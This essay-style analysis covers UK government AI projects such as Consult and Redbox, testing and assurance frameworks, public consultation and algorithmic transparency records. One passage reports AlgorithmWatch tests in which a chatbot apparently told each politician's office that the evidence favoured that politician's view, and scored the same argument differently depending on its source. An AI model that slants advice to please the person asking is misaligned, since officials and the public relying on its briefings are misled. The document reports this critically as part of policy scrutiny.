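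None of these tests could have detected the fault Gilbert later pointed out, that the replies do not represent the public, because comparing Consult with human readers measures only how well it analyses the replies. Murray's letter still lists Consult among the tools with the highest public impact, and Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* credits it with saving 200,000 hours of manual review. That saving is useful while government continues to run consultations, but it is not evidence that government should rely on consultations.

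### The pilot that a department blocked

The system that a department's digital team refused had also passed its test. Gilbert told MPs that it "would work" but that probably nobody would ever put it into service. She says scoping includes working out how to deliver a solution, so getting the digital team's agreement should have been part of that stage.

She concluded instead that a central team does best with stand-alone products because "transforming Departments is harder". That is realistic, but it greatly limits what the team can achieve, since large departments and the NHS run the benefits and health services she most wants to change.

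### Whether competence is enough

i.AI hired the kind of engineers Gilbert wanted, and nothing in her account of these setbacks suggests bad code. The engineers lacked knowledge of other people's work, which they got by talking to them, sometimes late. She would agree, having called it critical to build products together with the people who will use them. But then "competence" has to mean much more than a four-hour coding test can measure.

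Even a very able team cannot settle some questions of fairness by skill. Suppose parole software assesses two groups of 100 prisoners each, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would reoffend after release. The software is equally good for both groups, in that it flags 60% of the people who would reoffend and is right about 60% of the people it flags. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who would not reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, including 8 of the 80 who would not reoffend. A prisoner who would not reoffend therefore has a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group and a 10% chance in the second.

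The engineers could equalise those chances, but only by letting one of the two 60% figures differ between the groups. No method avoids this conflict while the rates of offending differ and the predictions are imperfect. Gilbert is right that skill is necessary, since competent statisticians will notice the conflict that poor ones may miss. But choosing which kind of error to equalise is a decision about how the state should treat people, and statistical skill doesn't give anyone the authority to make it. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* describes a similar conflict, in which collecting more data about people's backgrounds helps to find bias but may reduce their privacy.

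Her theory of accidents also leaves out managers who knowingly release a flawed tool. An engineer may discover that a photo checker fails black women twice as often and report it, and a manager with a deadline may release it anyway, at which point the bias is no longer accidental. Red-teaming would not prevent this if the people who want the release also choose the outside testers and decide what to do with their findings.

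### A shared framework for testing

The government has since written down much of what Gilbert expects of a good engineer. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?*, a September 2025 post on the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) blog, announced a testing framework by specialists from across departments. The framework has 11 principles, a list of qualities to test for, guidance for each phase of a project and a set of tests from which teams choose what they need.

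The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, treats ethics as a "testable risk". A team should write down what could go wrong, such as unfairly denying someone a service, and include it in the test plan. In one example, a system misses 5% of the cases it should catch in one group and 9% in another, and the team must correct the gap if it is unacceptable. Teams should test again whenever the data or the model changes. Gilbert would probably agree with all of this.

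The framework bases the depth of testing on how much harm a system could do, which is a better basis than the system's stage of development. A spelling assistant needs light checks, while software that diagnoses illness or determines someone's legal rights needs exhaustive testing, possibly including an external audit before release.

That "possibly" is the weak point. The framework is, by its own description, a minimum baseline but also "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and it leaves release decisions to the senior officials and boards responsible for the system. A department in a hurry can persuade itself that its system is low-risk. A firmer version might even have helped Gilbert with the blocked pilot, because the digital team would have had to name the test that the system failed.

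### Involving the public

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, thinks technical testing leaves out the people a tool affects. Nesta's *Successfully embedding AI in public services will require public oversight* says officials introduced the Home Office's visa algorithm and the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition without properly checking their limits, training staff or consulting the public. Gilbert would see the first two failings as unprofessional work. The lack of consultation is a separate complaint, because the public might object to facial recognition even if it worked perfectly.

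Nesta proposes bringing together members of the public, especially those a tool is most likely to affect, to learn how it works and discuss which risks they would accept. Their conclusions go into a label that officials can read alongside the technical results. When Nesta tried this with earthquake survivors in Antakya, Turkey, most participants supported an AI tool for assessing building damage. Participants did not need a technical background to give useful comments.

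i.AI put Consult through a version of the process in 2025, with 144 people in 18 sessions, and reported strong support. The participants particularly welcomed the human checks, which are the part that the Scottish reviewers hoped to scale back. If i.AI does that, it should ask the public again. The label is also only advice, so officials may read an unfavourable one and carry on.

### Who applies the standards

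Gilbert's strong reply to all of this is that written standards do nothing without people who can apply them. In *From AI Principles to AI Assurance*, a study largely by staff of the communications regulator Ofcom, Cross, Gutmann and colleagues found it hard to turn high-level principles into objective audit criteria, partly because the principles are subjective. For example, two honest auditors could easily disagree about what counts as additional bias under i.AI's line on fairness. Outside checks also need skilled people. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* warns that even rigorous evaluations may fall short if people lack confidence in the assessors' competence, professionalism and impartiality.

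Better hiring can give a team everything on that list except impartiality about its own product. Skilled staff are also scarce. Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that i.AI had 46 employees that June instead of the promised 70, and had spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March. DSIT mainly blamed recruitment delays, and Gilbert had already told MPs about the hiring freeze. If the government's best-known AI team could not find enough good engineers, most departments and councils will have to manage with fewer.

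Officials without technical training most need a written standard. An official who buys a photo checker may be unable to read its code, but can still ask the supplier for rejection rates by sex and skin colour and refuse to sign the contract without them. Someone with Gilbert's training would be much better at spotting a badly designed test, and one such person could check many of a department's purchases.

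## Openness and public trust

Gilbert ran i.AI under a policy she calls radical transparency. The team published its code, evaluations and failures, and explained on its blog what it was building and why. She told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that she wanted a "two-way conversation with the public", partly to reassure people that government meant its AI tools to benefit them.

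### Competence and intent

Gilbert thinks people will trust a team that is good at its job and means well. On EY's podcast *AI Pioneers* (2026), she called this building trust through "competency and intent". In her interview with Harvey Nash, she said publishing all the code and evaluations was a way of "really proving to people" that the team built things well and in the public's interests.

Gilbert is right to ask for both competence and good intentions, because a capable team could build an efficient system for wrongly refusing benefits, and a kind but careless one could build a chatbot that gives bad advice. But competence is much easier to prove by publishing code than good intentions are. Strangers can find mistakes in the code, whereas almost any department will say that it is acting in the public interest. The software that identifies letters from vulnerable benefit claimants could,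 with a few changes, identify the claimants least likely to complain.

Admitting failure is better evidence of good intent, because a team that only wanted good publicity would keep quiet. i.AI continued to admit failures after Gilbert left, when it explained why it was closing Redbox and published the prescriptions tool's poor results. Gilbert told MPs about the pilot that a department's digital team blocked, but she named neither the department nor the system, so other teams can learn little from it. A central team needs the goodwill of departments, which probably limits how many of its failures it can publish in full.

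### Inequality as a choice

Gilbert wants AI to help reduce inequality. She told Harvey Nash that she wants everybody to have a basic level of safety, care and health. She thinks AI will not bring this about by itself, because there is already a digital divide and nobody should expect the people on the wrong side of it to be "magically swept up and supported". In *Interview Of The Week*, she described two possible futures to Schenker. In one, big technology companies dominate, the rich get much richer, many people lose their jobs and health services favour white people even more than they do now. In the other, everyone gets a good education, a decent standard of living and preventive healthcare. She refuses to predict the future and thinks people should ask what it should hold instead.

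She also argues that people who are healthier and better supported cost the state less. She is especially interested in older people, whom AI could protect from scams and help to find services. By her figures, one in ten GP appointments in the UK goes to an older person whose underlying problem is loneliness. At TBI, her Promethean Project brings governments and companies together to write open-source software that poorer countries could use almost for free. This would help, but a government that cannot afford engineers to write software may also struggle to maintain it.

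Gilbert is surely right that either future is possible, but she is less convincing about who chooses between them. She holds consumers partly responsible for refusing technology that harms them. But a benefits claimant cannot take the claim to another government the way people can delete an app they dislike. In public services, ministers and officials make the choice, so claimants need some way to influence them.

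### What an outsider can check

When a tool's code is open, outside engineers can check what instructions it gives the language model and what data it stores, and look for security flaws. Other teams can also reuse the code, as the Department for Business and Trade did with Redbox. But the code doesn't show how officials used Redbox, such as whether someone shortened a speech with it or drafted advice on cutting a benefit without checking the result. It also doesn't show how the underlying models work, because they belong to private companies.

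Published evaluations let outsiders test a team's claims about performance. For example, readers could see from the figures in the Scottish trial of Consult that the evaluators' summary of the rankings was too generous. However, the claim that the team publishes "all the evaluations" is an exaggeration, since the same trial relied on an earlier i.AI study that the team had not published. A tool may also change after its evaluation, as with Caddy.

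A blog post about a new project is weaker evidence, but it states a purpose that outsiders can later hold the team to. The team can also publish it while the design is still easy to change.

The government has a form for such disclosures, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. A department fills in what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and what could go wrong, and the government publishes the record on GOV.UK.

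### The Redbox record

DSIT published its record for Redbox in April 2025, three months after Gilbert left. Anyone could learn from it that the tool let civil servants choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that i.AI's head of AI engineering was responsible for the tool. Users had put 7,000 documents through Redbox that February, including invoices, policies and grant evaluations. A journalist or an MP could use these details to ask good questions.

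The entries on safety are much less detailed. Under performance, DSIT wrote that Redbox "passed testing by the i.AI team", without describing the tests or giving a result. It mentioned a full risk register but listed only "a couple" of the risks, one of which was that people would use the chat like a search engine although it could not search the internet. It also reported that the data protection officer had signed off the privacy assessment, but not what the assessment found. Readers learn that officials carried out checks but have to take the quality of those checks on trust.

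One entry is in dispute. DSIT answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, so it gave no details of a company, its role or how government chose it. But *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, a 2026 analysis by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Germany and Switzerland, says that the consultancy Accenture partly developed Redbox. DSIT and AlgorithmWatch may be describing different versions or periods. If AlgorithmWatch is right about the version in the record, DSIT left out information that the form is specifically meant to collect.

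The record also went out of date quickly, because the developers were releasing a new version more than once a week.

### Requests for the prompts

DSIT kept what users typed into Redbox for 30 days and stated that the data was "not accessible, even to administrators". On the day it published this, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025) summarised a New Scientist story in which departments said they did not retain the prompts civil servants entered. Jon Baines, the firm's senior data protection specialist, called it "surprising" that government could not retrieve them. He accepted that, under court rulings, public bodies need not keep such records before archiving, but he thought it could still be very important to keep prompts that might have helped to develop policy.

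New Scientist had more success with an earlier request, which obtained seven questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. According to AlgorithmWatch, they included which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected wider requests as "vexatious". In a refusal on the UK government website, DSIT relied on tribunal rulings that a request can be vexatious just because of the work it would cause, even if the person asking has good motives.

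These refusals came after Gilbert had left, and nothing suggests she had a part in them. There is also a reasonable case for keeping chats private. Officials who expected their half-formed questions to appear in a newspaper might use ChatGPT on their own phones instead, which would be less secure and no more open. Deleting chats after a month also limits the damage from a leak.

The main safeguard in Redbox was that officials would check its answers, but nobody can find out whether they do if nobody can read the chats. Auditors could have read a sample in confidence and published the totals. Unreadable chats are also hard to defend as a model for later tools under *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's information regulator. Under this guidance, prompts and outputs from work use fall under freedom of information law if the public body holds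 them. Where a tool keeps past conversations, staff must search it when a request covers them, and they should move official information into the ordinary records system. A department can hardly do either with chats that its own administrators cannot open.

### Why the wording of a question matters

AlgorithmWatch wants to see real prompts because small changes in a question can change the advice. In one of its tests, a chatbot drafted replies to two German politicians who had each asked what the evidence on AI regulation supported. It told the centre-left politician's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and the centre-right politician's office that the evidence favoured caution, with "medium" confidence both times. In another test, a chatbot rated an argument for nuclear power 0.78 out of 1 when it came from a university research institute, but 0.58 when the same words came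 from a foundation known for opposing nuclear power.

AlgorithmWatch makes the first result sound more surprising than it is. The two emails came from different parties but also expressed opposite views on regulation, so the chatbot may have just agreed with whoever was asking. That would still be a serious fault in a tool for briefing ministers. The tests were small, the effect did not appear every time, and AlgorithmWatch had to guess what officials type because it could not obtain enough real examples. It has therefore shown that this kind of slant is possible, but not that it has affected a decision in Whitehall.

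Checking facts won't catch a slant, just as it would not have helped with Gilbert's three answers on North Sea oil. AlgorithmWatch complains that official guidance tells people to review AI output but not how to detect a slant. It proposes that officials treat each answer as a first draft full of choices they did not make, and record how they challenged those choices.

Disclosure also depends on what counts as official use. When AlgorithmWatch asked for the prompts of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in that role. He had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts.

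The question has become more pressing in Britain since Redbox closed. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini and that the Ministry of Justice has a deal to give 2,500 staff ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot read the code of these products, as they could with Redbox, so they depend more on what departments disclose about how staff use them.

### How many records there are

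The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, thought departments were disclosing far too little. Its *Use of AI in Government* (2025), published in March, warned that slow progress on transparency and standards was putting public trust at risk. Only 33 records existed in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for its departments. PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025) noted that just 18 of the records came from central government. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had told the committee that expanding AI without public confidence could lead people to withdraw consent for the use of their data.

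DSIT's most senior official, Sarah Munby, did not dispute this, telling the committee that "there's more to do on transparency" (Computer Weekly, *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*). The total then rose quickly, reaching 59 by May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025). Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* puts it at more than 70 in 2025, and departments have kept adding to it. By November 2026, the register (UK government, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*) included tools as different as a mortgage calculator and software that assesses offenders' risk of reoffending.

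A rising total is good news, but it does not show how many tools are missing. When an MP asked in February 2026 whether the government kept a register of AI systems, the minister, Ian Murray, pointed to these same records (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). They list only what departments have declared, so they do not help anyone find undeclared tools.

Murray said the standard covers tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public". Redbox arguably did neither, since the public never used it and DSIT said it was not part of any decision-making process. DSIT deserves some credit for publishing a record anyway. Another department could easily conclude that its chatbot is out of scope, even if officials use it every day to prepare advice for ministers.

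People cannot learn from a page on GOV.UK whether a tool has affected them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people often do not know when AI is being used in a way that affects their rights. An asylum seeker could read the GOV.UK record for a summarising tool and still not know whether a caseworker had used it on their interview. Telling applicants when a tool has been used on their case would help them more than publishing more records.

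### Pope on understanding and changing services

Richard Pope, who gave evidence alongside Gilbert, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that government should treat transparency as governance rather than as "nice to have". He said public services improve when people outside them can see how they work and press for changes, but software tends to hide how they work. His example was universal credit, the main working-age benefit, which uses data from many sources and calculates people's earnings in real time. Even the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity with a close interest in benefits, finds it very hard to understand how the system works.

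Pope blamed a fashion borrowed from American technology companies for services so smooth that users never see what is happening. He wants public services to explain users' rights and the law behind a decision, and to tell users when one department will pass their data to another.

Gilbert strongly agreed and asked for more openness about government spending. She estimated that the share of major spending that was evaluated had risen from about 8% in 2019 to about half, and she wanted ministers to stop funding what did not work.

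Their proposals are compatible, but they help different people. Her code and evaluations are mainly useful to someone who wants to inspect the builders' work. A claimant whose payment has fallen needs to know which figure changed, where it came from and how to correct it. i.AI could publish everything it has and still not answer those questions. Pope's proposal is harder to carry out, because the departments that run the services would have to redesign them.

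Research described by the Open Government Partnership found that members of the public might not look for transparency records themselves but were glad they existed, and wanted specialists to examine them on their behalf. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data similarly argues that civil society organisations can use the records and explain them to everyone else. This is a good reason to publish technical material that few people will read or understand, provided that charities and journalists have the time and skill to read it.

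### Coldicutt on services that work

Rachel Coldicutt, who runs the research organisation Careful Industries, told the same committee that "the way that you win trust is by things working." Most people do not think about government most of the time, and they notice a service only when it fails. At an airport recently, she had stood behind someone whose QR code would not scan. There was no other way to check in, and flights out of the country left only every other day. She wants services that still work for people when they are at their most vulnerable, with a fallback when the technology fails.

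Coldicutt was also wary of asking the public to do too much. Government already holds a lot of data about where people get stuck, and she would start with that data, then ask the public specific questions. She had learned from a citizens' assembly in Liverpool that officials get lost in jargon, while the public have clear ideas about the experience they want, including accountability.

This is a fair challenge to radical transparency, because knowing that the code is open won't make people feel better about an hour spent on hold. Gilbert could reply that working services are the competence half of her formula, and she told the committee that the new Government Digital Service should be judged on results such as the public's experience of services.

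People's experiences of a service are a poor guide to whether it deserves trust when they can't see its failures. If a chatbot wrongly discourages someone from claiming a benefit, they may go on trusting it. A black woman whose passport photo fails an automatic check sees her own rejection, but not how often the check fails for other people. Somebody therefore has to publish the error rates for each group.
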